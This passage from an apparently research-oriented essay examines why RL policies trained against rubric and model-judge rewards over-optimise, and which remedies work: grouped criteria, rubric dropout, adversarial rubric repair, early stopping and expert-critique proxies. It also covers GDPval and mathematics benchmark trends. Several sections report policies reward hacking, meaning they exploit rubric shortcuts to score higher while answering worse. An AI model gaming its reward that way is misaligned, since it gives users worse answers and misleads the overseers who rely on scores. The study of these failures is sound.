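Liu and colleagues' experiment used a model to measure true quality, and that model was wrong. Most of the evidence on over-optimisation shares the weakness of relying on a model for this measurement. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model, and Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three language models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to apply criteria that physicians had written, but no physician graded the answers.

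Some evidence supports these references. Mahmoud and colleagues report that each member of their panel matched medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as such experts match one another. But this is again agreement on ordinary answers, and only when they are graded with a rubric. The finding that the untrained model was better came from grading without a rubric.

Strong judges can also disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare, without a rubric, the trained and untrained policies' answers to science questions. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90 per cent of cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1 per cent. At least one judge must be badly wrong about these answers, and the study can't show which.

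The medical results are more trustworthy, because the two judges and the physicians' criteria agree on the direction of the effect, and a reader can see that 11,000 characters is too much for a worried parent. The size of the loss is less certain. These studies underestimate over-optimisation if a reference model shares some of the training judge's weaknesses, and overestimate it if the reference model penalises long answers more than patients would.

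### How much the remedies recover

Researchers have tried to limit the damage by improving the judge, by changing how the rubric turns into a score, and by stopping sooner.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping the criteria and awarding a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the lease rubric, the right to terminate (5 points) and the correct notice period (4 points) could form one group. A summary that states the right but gets the period wrong, and meets the other positive criteria, scores 10/14 when each criterion is scored separately. With the two grouped, it scores 5/14, and using plainer language can't recover the lost points.

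Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, which also has a model rewrite each group and add a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8 with slightly better coverage. Letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score did about as well (36.7), which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that adding up weights is brittle. The untrained model had scored 54.1, so even the best of these changes recovered less than two fifths of the loss. The missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues blame therefore probably matter as well.

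*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) leaves the criteria unchanged but ignores a random selection of them at each training step. It scores all attempts at the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly. A policy that has found a shortcut to satisfying one criterion therefore gets no reward for it on many of the steps, while better answers score higher under almost any selection.

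Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge and checked every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much. When no criteria were dropped, Sonnet's score for the medical policy peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and averaged 28.2 between steps 400 and 600. In science, it fell from 67.5 to an average of 50.4. Dropping about half the criteria raised those later averages to 30.1 in medicine and 57.4 in science.

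| Remedy | Loss without it | Loss with it | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge, medicine (seven-point scale) | 2.26 | 0.95 | 58% |
| Stronger judge, science (seven-point scale) | 1.65 | 0.31 | 81% |
| Grouped criteria, same wording, medicine | 28.1 | 19.2 | 32% |
| Grouped and rewritten criteria, medicine | 28.1 | 17.3 | 38% |
| Dropping half the criteria, medicine | 3.0 | 1.1 | about two thirds |
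| Dropping half the criteria, science | 17.1 | 10.1 | 41% |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because the loss for dropout is measured from the peak of the run without dropout, while the loss for the other remedies is measured from the untrained model.

Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers did worse than changing nothing (27.0, compared with 28.2). This casts doubt on concentrating on criteria that still distinguish between drafts, since those may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on video scripts by writing new criteria instead of giving the old ones more weight.

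A developer can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that passes every criterion, another confirms that it is bad, and a third repairs the rubric. For the lease, the first model might well produce draft C. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics, though often by a small margin. GPT-4.1, the model that Liu and colleagues' policy had fooled, judged those comparisons.

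GRPO penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model, but this safeguard offers limited protection. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty didn't prevent reward hacking. In the medical experiments, it restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

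In both of Yang and colleagues' 8B experiments, stopping training at the peak score would have beaten dropout. The peaks without dropout, 31.2 and 67.5, were higher than the later averages with dropout, and dropout hardly raised the peaks. Part of that advantage comes from choosing the peak in hindsight, because the highest of thirty noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training score doesn't show it. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked long before. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers after being given the rubric, and the software then measures how much probability the policy assigns to those answers without it. While the policy is still learning what the rubric requires, the probabilities with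 and without the rubric move closer together. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

Experts could do the checking instead. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 test prompts at each checkpoint. If an expert took an hour to grade each answer and charged $100, that would cost $30,000 per checkpoint, or $540,000 for 18 checkpoints. This is a small fraction of the cost of having experts grade every training attempt. The experts would also notice if the policy had stopped doing the task.

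Stopping training early can't help if the damage begins at once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical training with checks along the way, and appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A copy of the model trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, with no reinforcement learning, did better. It reached 66.3 for appropriateness and also improved on HealthBench, although its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5 per cent.

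## Making a few expert judgements go further

Experts who check a model during training can tell the developer when to stop, and they can also explain what is wrong with the latest drafts. The developer can use these explanations to correct the cheap scorer before training resumes. It would then matter much less that experts can't grade every draft, because they would need to read only a small share of them.

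Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks without an answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and had to plan the best first experiment that could be finished in about a week. Stronger models served as the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each text and scored it out of 100.

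The cheap scorer, or proxy, was another copy of the model in training, prompted to act as a judge. A company would have to do much the same with its own best model.

### The training loop

In one version, Ye and Benton corrected the proxy by rewriting its instructions. For the stories, the loop went as follows:

1. The policy writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores some of them.
2. The expert model reads ten stories, along with its own critiques and the proxy's, and writes a rubric that should make the proxy grade more as the expert does. It repeats this to produce 20 candidate rubrics.
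3. The software compares the scores from each rubric with the expert's scores on 800 stories. The three rubrics that agree best with the expert together become the new scorer.
4. The policy trains against this scorer for 50 steps.
5. The expert scores about 100 new stories. If the scores have not clearly fallen, the policy trains for another 50 steps. If they have, the loop starts again with the policy's latest stories.

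The frequent checks are there because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had happened.

In the other version, they fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. Every few hundred steps, the expert critiqued a new batch of texts, and they trained the proxy on those critiques too.

Fresh feedback seems to matter. Ye and Benton used each of the fine-tuned story proxies from successive rounds to train a new copy of the original model. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's stories, but after several hundred training steps the later ones agreed with the expert better. Training with the later proxies also recovered the full gain, while training with the first-round proxy did not. The later proxies had also learned from more feedback in total, so freshness may not explain the whole difference.

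### How many expert grades the loop saved

For comparison, Ye and Benton trained both models directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded texts and raised the scores the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They stopped there because with further training the texts became too alike. The table shows how much of these gains the methods that need fewer expert scores recovered.

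| Scorer used in training | Stories: gain recovered | Stories: expert grades | Plans: gain recovered | Plans: expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% (39 points) | On the order of 100,000 | 100% (18 points) | On the order of 100,000 |
| Proxy, never updated | 8% | For checks only | 39% | For checks only |
| Proxy with updated rubrics | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
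| Proxy fine-tuned on less feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on more feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

Updating the rubrics helped with stories but not with plans, where the proxy did slightly better with its original instructions. Even with stories, most of the improvement came early, and nearly every story soon scored high under the later rubrics. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has trained against the proxy, its drafts become harder to judge through instructions alone.

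The rubric method used about 3,000 expert grades for the stories. Each rubric drew on only ten stories, so most of the grades were used to choose between rubrics and check whether quality had dropped. Ye and Benton also tried giving the proxy complete examples of the expert's grading, which mostly worked less well than rubrics. Asking the expert about the drafts where the expert and proxy disagreed most worked no better than picking drafts at random.

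Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needs a large first batch of expert critiques. Fine-tuning on too few made the story proxy agree less with the expert than before, so Ye and Benton started with at least 3,000. A law firm with 200 graded summaries would probably do better to write a rubric.

### Why critiques worked better than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in their largest run. Each update made the proxy's scores agree with the expert's again, but within 200 steps the policy was over-optimising again. A proxy trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

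A low score for the grocer's memo doesn't show whether the expert objected to the length, the arithmetic or the advice. If most of the bad memos happen to be long, the proxy can predict the expert's scores well by giving long memos low scores. The policy then learns to write short memos with the same bad advice. A critique that identifies the bank loan as the fault gives the proxy a more useful basis for scoring.

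The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the proxies that learned from critiques wrote an analysis before grading, while the one that learned from scores gave a number immediately. Some of the critiques' advantage may therefore come from the reasoning, which also made a difference in Liu and colleagues' experiments, rather than from the expert's words. Training a proxy to reason while showing it only the scores would help settle this.

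### A tenfold saving with human experts

If a human expert takes an hour to grade each draft, a tenfold saving would cut the bill for 100,000 grades from $10 million to $1 million, and the work from 100,000 hours to 10,000, or five person-years. Asking for critiques as well need not add much time, since the time GDPval's graders took already included explaining their rankings. Grading a run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would still cost $53 million after a tenfold saving.

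The experts would also have an easier schedule. With direct training, every update has to wait for them. In the lighter of the two fine-tuning runs for research plans, the expert critiqued 3,000 plans at the start and another 1,500 after every 250 steps. A team of 200 people could critique 1,500 memos in a working day and then be free until the next batch.

But Ye and Benton did not test whether the saving holds for people. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points, but this was random variation in a single grader. A group of 200 consultants would also have different standards, so the proxy would have to learn from critiques that contradict each other.

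Disagreement among experts would harm some parts of the loop more than others. Random errors largely cancel out in the average of 100 scores, so the check for falling quality would still work. A rubric based on ten critiques is more vulnerable, because those critiques might come from ten people with different tastes. The developer could have one lead expert write all ten, which would make the rubric consistent but tie it to that person's preferences.

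When experts disagree, as the Thai examiners did over the missing citation, critiques would at least help the developer find out why. The developer could then settle the question once and give the proxy the answer.

The same Opus models supplied the feedback and measured the results. Recovering 100 per cent of the gain therefore means that Opus rated the output as highly as it did after direct training, whether or not the output was as good. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large gap between rubrics and fine-tuning.

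### Rewarding reasoning that leads to an expert's answer

Developers can also ask experts to write good answers instead of grading attempts. The method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, called VeriFree, uses each answer to reward the policy's reasoning. The policy first reasons about a question. The software then adds the expert's reference answer after the reasoning and measures how likely the policy was to write it:

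reward = probability of the reference answer, given the question and the reasoning

Suppose the question is how much notice the grocer must give to leave its warehouse, and the reference answer is "eighteen months". In one attempt, the policy finds the right clause and then assigns this answer a probability of 0.8. In another, it confuses the clause with one about rent reviews and assigns the answer a probability of 0.1. Training favours the first attempt's reasoning, and no person or judge has to read either attempt.

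If only one wording counts as correct, this reward equals the average reward from sampling many answers and checking each against the reference. It is also less noisy, because it doesn't depend on which answer the policy happened to write.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. Its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam rose from 59.8 to 67.2 per cent, compared with 65.9 per cent when a small model checked the answers instead. Accuracy rose from 31.4 to 37.3 per cent in law and from 65.9 to 74.1 per cent in business. However, the researchers trained only on questions whose reference answers were shorter than seven tokens.

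The reward doesn't work for long answers because it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens. If the policy assigns each token of the reference answer a probability of 90 per cent, a six-token answer has a probability of 53 per cent, but a 1,000-token memo has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Every attempt at the memo then gets a reward close to zero, and the differences between attempts are too small to learn from.

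Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For the 1,000-token memo, reasoning that raises the typical token's probability from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the logarithm from −105.4 to −94.3, a difference that training can easily use. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, JEPO, which uses the logarithm as the reward for the reasoning and also trains the policy to imitate the reference answer that follows the reasoning.

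The VeriFree paper objects to the imitation part because it ignores how good the reasoning was. If the policy reasons its way to 7 apples and the correct answer is 6, imitation still trains it to write 6 after that reasoning. VeriFree also trains the policy to imitate the reference answer, but only weakly when the reasoning makes that answer unlikely.

For long answers, though, much of JEPO's benefit seems to come from imitation. Tang and colleagues trained models on mathematical proofs and measured the probability the models assigned to proofs that weren't in the training data. JEPO did better than plain imitation on this measure, but it did clearly worse when they removed its imitation part. Tang and colleagues did not grade proofs written by the models, because long proofs are hard to assess, so the results don't show whether the models had become better at writing them.

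*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested these rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. On proofs, VeriFree's reward produced no improvement. Rewards based on logarithms did about as well as plain imitation, but the models almost stopped reasoning. One model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens per proof to 9, so it had practically gone back to imitation. Forcing the models to keep reasoning gave results that were no better than imitation and often worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, so reasoning may eventually help with long answers, though with much more computing.

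### One reference among many good answers

Even with logarithms, the policy is still rewarded for reasoning that makes one expert's text more likely. Suppose the reference memo advises the grocer to supply a local chain. If the policy gives good reasons to wait a year instead, that memo becomes less likely and the reward is low. An attempt that recommends the local chain for bad reasons could earn more.

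Tang and colleagues explain that the reward leaves out acceptable answers other than the reference. It should add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, but listing them is usually impractical. For the notice period, a developer could list "18 months" and "a year and a half" alongside the reference. The VeriFree researchers added equivalent answers to their mathematics questions and got slightly better results, but nobody could list every good memo.

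*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its reward depends on how likely the policy is to write the reference answer after seeing its own answer. If the policy answers "18 months" and the reference is "eighteen months", the reference is very likely, so the answer should get nearly full marks. A partly correct answer can get partial credit. But if the reference memo recommends the local chain, a memo that recommends waiting would still make the reference unlikely and get a low reward, however good its arguments are.

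There is also direct evidence that a model can become much better at a task without becoming better at predicting the reference answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared two versions of a Llama model on mathematics problems. The version trained with right-or-wrong rewards solved 42.7 per cent of them, while the version trained only to imitate the reference answers solved 14.4 per cent. Yet the imitation-trained version was far better at predicting those answers, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 2.6 compared with 13.9. A developer who could measure only the likelihood of the reference answers would therefore have kept the worse model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that right-or-wrong rewards don't penalise a model for being extremely confident in a wrong answer.

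These methods therefore suit questions to which most experts would give the same short answer, such as whether a lease allows subletting or which tax rule applies. A lease summary is a harder case, because two lawyers would choose many of the same clauses but describe them differently. A strategy memo or an advertising campaign has too many good versions for one reference to be a reliable guide.

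### Learning from finished expert work

Training a model simply to imitate past work doesn't need a scorer, and professional firms already have archives of memos, summaries and campaigns to train on. Imitation can also be safer than training on a bad reward, as it was in the medical experiments with the worried parent.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) argues that a model doesn't learn to reason from imitating expert work, even with written reasoning added, as it does from reinforcement learning. In imitation training, the model also continues text written by experts, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

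The RARO method trains a critic using experts' answers. For each question, the critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer and tries to identify the expert's. The critic gets a reward when it is right, and the policy gets one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. The critic can also declare a tie, which gives the critic and the policy a partial reward each and keeps training stable when the answers are hard to tell apart. One model plays both roles, and the critic's training still includes old pairs of answers so that it doesn't forget earlier differences.

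The software can always label which answer came from the expert, so the critic can learn from every new attempt without more expert time. Like Ye and Benton's proxy, the critic improves along with the policy, but it doesn't need new critiques. Because it learns from many experts' answers, it may be able to accept a memo that reads like expert work but gives different advice from the expert's memo beside it.

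Cai and colleagues report that RARO beat the best alternatives without a verifier by 13.7 per cent on arithmetic puzzles and 8.2 per cent on harder mathematics. On the puzzles, it came close to training with a verifier. In poetry, the trained model's win rate against expert poems was 19.1 per cent higher than with the alternatives. The poetry result is weaker evidence because GPT-5 judged the poems, whereas accuracy in mathematics is easy to measure.

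A critic rewarded for recognising experts may learn to recognise their habits instead of their skill. If a firm's consultants never use em dashes, the critic can identify their work by checking for em dashes, and the policy will learn to avoid them without giving better advice. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this problem by inserting errors into expert solutions and labelling the altered solutions as bad. It also labels the policy's own solutions as good if they reach the expert's answer, so style no longer shows which solutions are good.

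A developer could easily insert errors into lawyers' summaries, for example by changing the notice period or deleting the ban on alcohol. It would be harder to find memos written by the policy that should count as good, because a memo has no final answer to compare with the expert's.

Where a program can check part of the work, developers can combine its checks with expert examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards a model both for passing a verifier and for resembling expert examples. Across three kinds of task, this method was as accurate as training on the verifier alone, and it produced more varied outputs, matched the experts' style more closely and reduced reward hacking. For the lease, a program could check the dates and amounts while a critic compared the summary with lawyers' summaries. The method still needs a working verifier and a moderate number of examples, and the researchers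 reduced but did not eliminate the instability of training against a critic.

Experts take longer to produce examples than critiques. At GDPval's average of seven hours per task, the 10,000 hours left after a tenfold reduction would be enough for 10,000 critiques but only about 1,400 finished pieces of work. Using an archive avoids that work, but its memos usually come without the conversations in which clients explained what they wanted. Once the critic can no longer distinguish the policy's memos from the archive's, its feedback is of little further use for training. A consultant, however, can often see how to improve a memo that is already as good as her own.

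## How fast open-ended work has improved

If scoring is the bottleneck, AI should improve more slowly at open-ended work than at work a program can check. GDPval suggests that AI has improved very quickly at professional work. In less than two years, the share of comparisons in which an OpenAI model's work beat or tied a professional's rose from one in eight to more than five in six.

### GDPval scores since GPT-4o

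| Model | Released | Wins or ties | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | Human experts |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | Human experts |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | Human experts |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% | Human experts |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | Human experts |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Not stated |

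Patwardhan and colleagues published the first results in September 2025. They call their figures for OpenAI's models win rates, but the figures probably include ties. Their figure for GPT-5 is 39.0 per cent, almost the same as the 38.8 per cent that OpenAI later reported for wins and ties together, so those for GPT-4o and o3 probably count ties too. The later scores come from OpenAI's announcements *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (2026) and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

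OpenAI says expert human judges graded the GPT-5.2 result but doesn't say who graded the two later models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes GDPval's method as blind comparison by experts and takes its results from the benchmark's public leaderboard, but this doesn't confirm that experts graded the two later models. The latest result known to have been graded by humans is therefore GPT-5.2's 70.9 per cent.

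Ties account for more than half of the rise in the combined share of wins and ties from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Clear wins rose from 35.5 to 49.8 per cent of comparisons, and ties from 3.3 to 21.1 per cent. Losses still fell from 61 to 29 per cent, a large change in four months. Some of that change may not come from training, since GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, according to OpenAI.

The score rose by only 1.9 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Progress may have slowed, but scores may also be nearing the highest that GDPval allows in practice, because experts sometimes prefer the worse piece of work. If GPT-4o's work was always worse than the professional's, the experts recognised this 87.5 per cent of the time. If they are equally good at recognising when a model's work is better, a model that always beat the professional would score at least 87.5 per cent, and perhaps not much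 more. GPT-5.5's score is already close to 87.5 per cent.

### The same months in mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6 per cent for the model of that name, released in September 2026.

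The two figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

| Model | Original problems | Corrected problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
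| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's score on the corrected problems, which is about twice its score on the original ones. A good part of the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent therefore comes from correcting the test.

Up to April 2026, the mathematics score on the original problems rose by about 30 points. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI's GDPval score rose by 46 points. At face value, open-ended work improved faster than mathematics, the opposite of what we would expect if scoring were the bottleneck.

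But a point on one scale can represent a different amount of improvement from a point on the other. Suppose every memo by a professional deserves 70 marks out of 100. If a model's memos all improved from 69 marks to 71, its score in comparisons with the professionals would rise from 0 to 100 per cent. In mathematics, a model can get much better at a problem and still score nothing because it hasn't reached the answer.

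The tasks also differ in difficulty, because mathematicians wrote the Tier 4 problems to be extremely hard, while GDPval's tasks are ordinary work for a professional. A model that scored 100 per cent on the mathematics test would have solved every problem. A score of 100 per cent on GDPval would mean only that the model's work was never worse than one professional's, and would not show how much better that work could be.

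### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

After GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched from its own GDPval figures to a version run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GDPval-AA uses the 220 published tasks, but it compares models' work with other models' work and turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. If d is the first model's rating minus the second's, then

chance that the first model's work wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

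GDPval-AA ratings can't be compared across editions, so a higher rating in a later edition doesn't show how much models have improved. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led the first edition with 1428, and that Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. The current edition uses a panel of judges and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866, so its work should beat the DeepSeek model's about 82 per cent of the time.

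In the second edition, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula, Sol's work would win about 56 of 100 comparisons with Astra's. Astra also took fewer turns, or rounds of working on a task. It averaged 24, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

A model that stops sooner may leave more mistakes in its files. Or its work may be more concise and the judges may underrate it, as model judges often do with shorter texts. OpenAI trained Astra to leave out information the task doesn't need. The fall in rating is consistent with both explanations.

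Astra did much better than Sol on AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, with linked tasks and thousands of source files. Its rating was about 90 points higher, enough to win about 63 of every 100 comparisons between them. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's analysis improved and that it met more of the rubrics' criteria, but that its presentation got worse.

Comparing the same two models on many tests is a fairer way to examine the prediction than comparing different models' progress on two tests.

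| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's database migration tasks | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional workflows in 55 fields) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI's design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| AA-Briefcase | – | About 90 Elo higher |
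| GDPval-AA v2 | – | About 45 Elo lower |

Astra gained 21 points on database migration, where a program can test whether the migrated database works, but less than 3 on design, where taste matters most. This fits the claim that scoring is the bottleneck, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI built several of the tests itself and doesn't explain how it scored them.

The previous generation showed a different pattern. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, released eleven weeks apart, the score on OpenAI's internal management consulting tasks rose from 31.3 to 43.2 per cent. That is a gain of 11.9 points, slightly more than the 10.5 points gained on the corrected mathematics problems. Of these tests, the consulting tasks are probably the closest to the grocer's memo. If their scorer can be trusted, such work improved as much as mathematics in at least this one step, measured in percentage points.

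### Faults that needed no taste to find

Fast early progress fits the bottleneck claim better if the early faults were easy to find. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the experts' reasons for preferring the professional's work. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they didn't supply, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting.

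More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86 per cent of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. Without retraining the model, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that told it to turn each page into an image and inspect the image before finishing. GPT-5 then inspected its own work in 97 per cent of runs, up from 15 per cent. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64 per cent, and experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often.

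A missing file or a black square is easy to detect, so developers could train models to avoid such faults without a scorer that can assess strategy. A model that stopped making these mistakes would win many more comparisons even if its advice stayed the same.

Clean formatting can't account for everything. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work and rated about 3 per cent catastrophic and another 26 per cent bad. In 23 per cent of cases they disagreed with the first grader and thought the model's work was better. The remaining half or so was usable but weaker than the professional's, for example because it lacked helpful detail, which clean formatting alone wouldn't fix.

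GPT-5's results also varied with task length. Models won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. Longer tasks leave more room for both ordinary mistakes and poor judgement, so this pattern doesn't show which was holding the models back.

### Skills carried over from mathematics and code

Developers mostly use problems with checkable answers to train models to reason, and the skill seems to help with professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that o3 and GPT-5 both did better on GDPval when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 29.1 per cent, more than twice as much as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. But the newer models differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to reasoning.

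A better measure of this carry-over, or transfer, would compare two kinds of training:

transfer = gain on open-ended work from training on checkable tasks ÷ gain from training on open-ended work directly

DeepSeek's published results for R1 allow a rough estimate of transfer, meaning the gain from reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning as a share of the gain from the later round that included preference rewards. On one benchmark of user preference, reasoning training added 5.7 points and the later round added 25.5, so transfer was about 22 per cent. On the other, reasoning training lowered the score by 3.8 points and the later round raised it by 16.7, so transfer was about minus 23 per cent.

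These ratios are crude because the two rounds started from different versions of the model, the later round also included more reasoning training, and one benchmark shared a grading prompt with the preference data. They still suggest that, in early 2025, training on checkable tasks was a poor substitute for training on what users wanted. Training on checkable tasks may work better for GDPval, where accurate calculation and careful use of files matter more than they do in chat.

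A company could measure how much training on office work adds by training one copy of a model on mathematics and code alone and another on the same tasks plus office work, then asking experts to compare the two copies' memos blind. OpenAI's announcements report no such experiment. Habits such as checking one's own output would probably carry over well from coding to office work, since a coding agent learns to run its tests before finishing. It is less clear why practice at proofs would help a model decide whether the grocer should wait a year.

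### Training aimed at office work

OpenAI says it also put particular effort into improving GPT-5.4's spreadsheets, presentations and documents. On an internal test of the spreadsheet work junior investment bankers do, the model scored 87.3 per cent, up from 68.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. In 68 per cent of comparisons, human raters preferred its presentations to GPT-5.2's, partly because they looked better and varied more. Its GDPval score rose by 12 points, while its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with many broken tests, rose by only 2.

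OpenAI doesn't say how it scored this work in training. It could have used rubrics, model judges, examples from experts or all three, and better tools may also have helped. Whatever the mixture, it produced a large gain on tasks that have no complete answer key. This is evidence against any version of the bottleneck claim in which cheap scorers are useless, but it is compatible with one in which they help until most drafts satisfy them.

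The GPT-5.4 results also support a rival explanation for code's lead, which is that companies have put more effort into it. Models improved sharply at spreadsheets when OpenAI concentrated on them, which suggests that effort matters a lot. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* says that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat professionals at software development, which is unsurprising given developers' focus on automating their own jobs. If companies had put as much money into marketing campaigns, perhaps models would have improved as quickly at those.

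However, effort and scoring are hard to separate. Companies have more reason to invest in a kind of work when they can see whether each experiment worked, so easy scoring may be one cause of the investment in code. Another may be that engineers know their own field well and can sell coding tools to one another. An outsider can't tell how much of the money would have gone into code if memos were equally easy to score.

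### What the request leaves out

GDPval gives a model everything it needs in one request. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge (what professionals know but haven't written down), on proprietary software or on conversations between people. In a separate experiment, they cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length by leaving out context such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had difficulty working out what was missing.

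Transformer saw a similar pattern across occupations in the first results. Models did well when they had the brief, the data and the requirements, and less well in jobs that involve building relationships over time or working out what a client really wants.

This bottleneck would remain even with a perfect scorer. If the grocer's owner will never borrow again and nobody tells the model, it can't learn this from training on other firms' memos, but it might from his emails and past accounts. Astra's gain on AA-Briefcase, which has thousands of source files, suggests that models are getting better at using such material.

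Scoring still matters for some of this. A model can learn to ask the owner about loans before it writes, and OpenAI reports that Astra asks targeted questions when the answer could change the result. To train that behaviour, someone has to decide which questions were worth asking. A model can also learn some kinds of tacit knowledge from an expert's verdicts. An experienced consultant may reliably reject bad plans without being able to explain why, and a model can learn from her verdicts unless they depend on information it doesn't have, such as something she heard in a conversation.

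Another limit appears when somebody uses the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional needs 404 minutes for an average GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the attempt isn't good enough, the professional does the task from scratch:

time = model's time + 109 + (1 − win rate) × 404

With GPT-5, the total time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 per cent. If GPT-5.5 is as fast as GPT-5 and its 84.9 per cent counts as the win rate, the total falls to about 175 minutes, 62 per cent of it spent on review. Even if the model never failed, the professional would still spend 109 minutes on review. A client who can't trust a memo unchecked still needs an expert to read it, even though training may no longer need an expert to read every draft.

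### Progress measured by the same scorers

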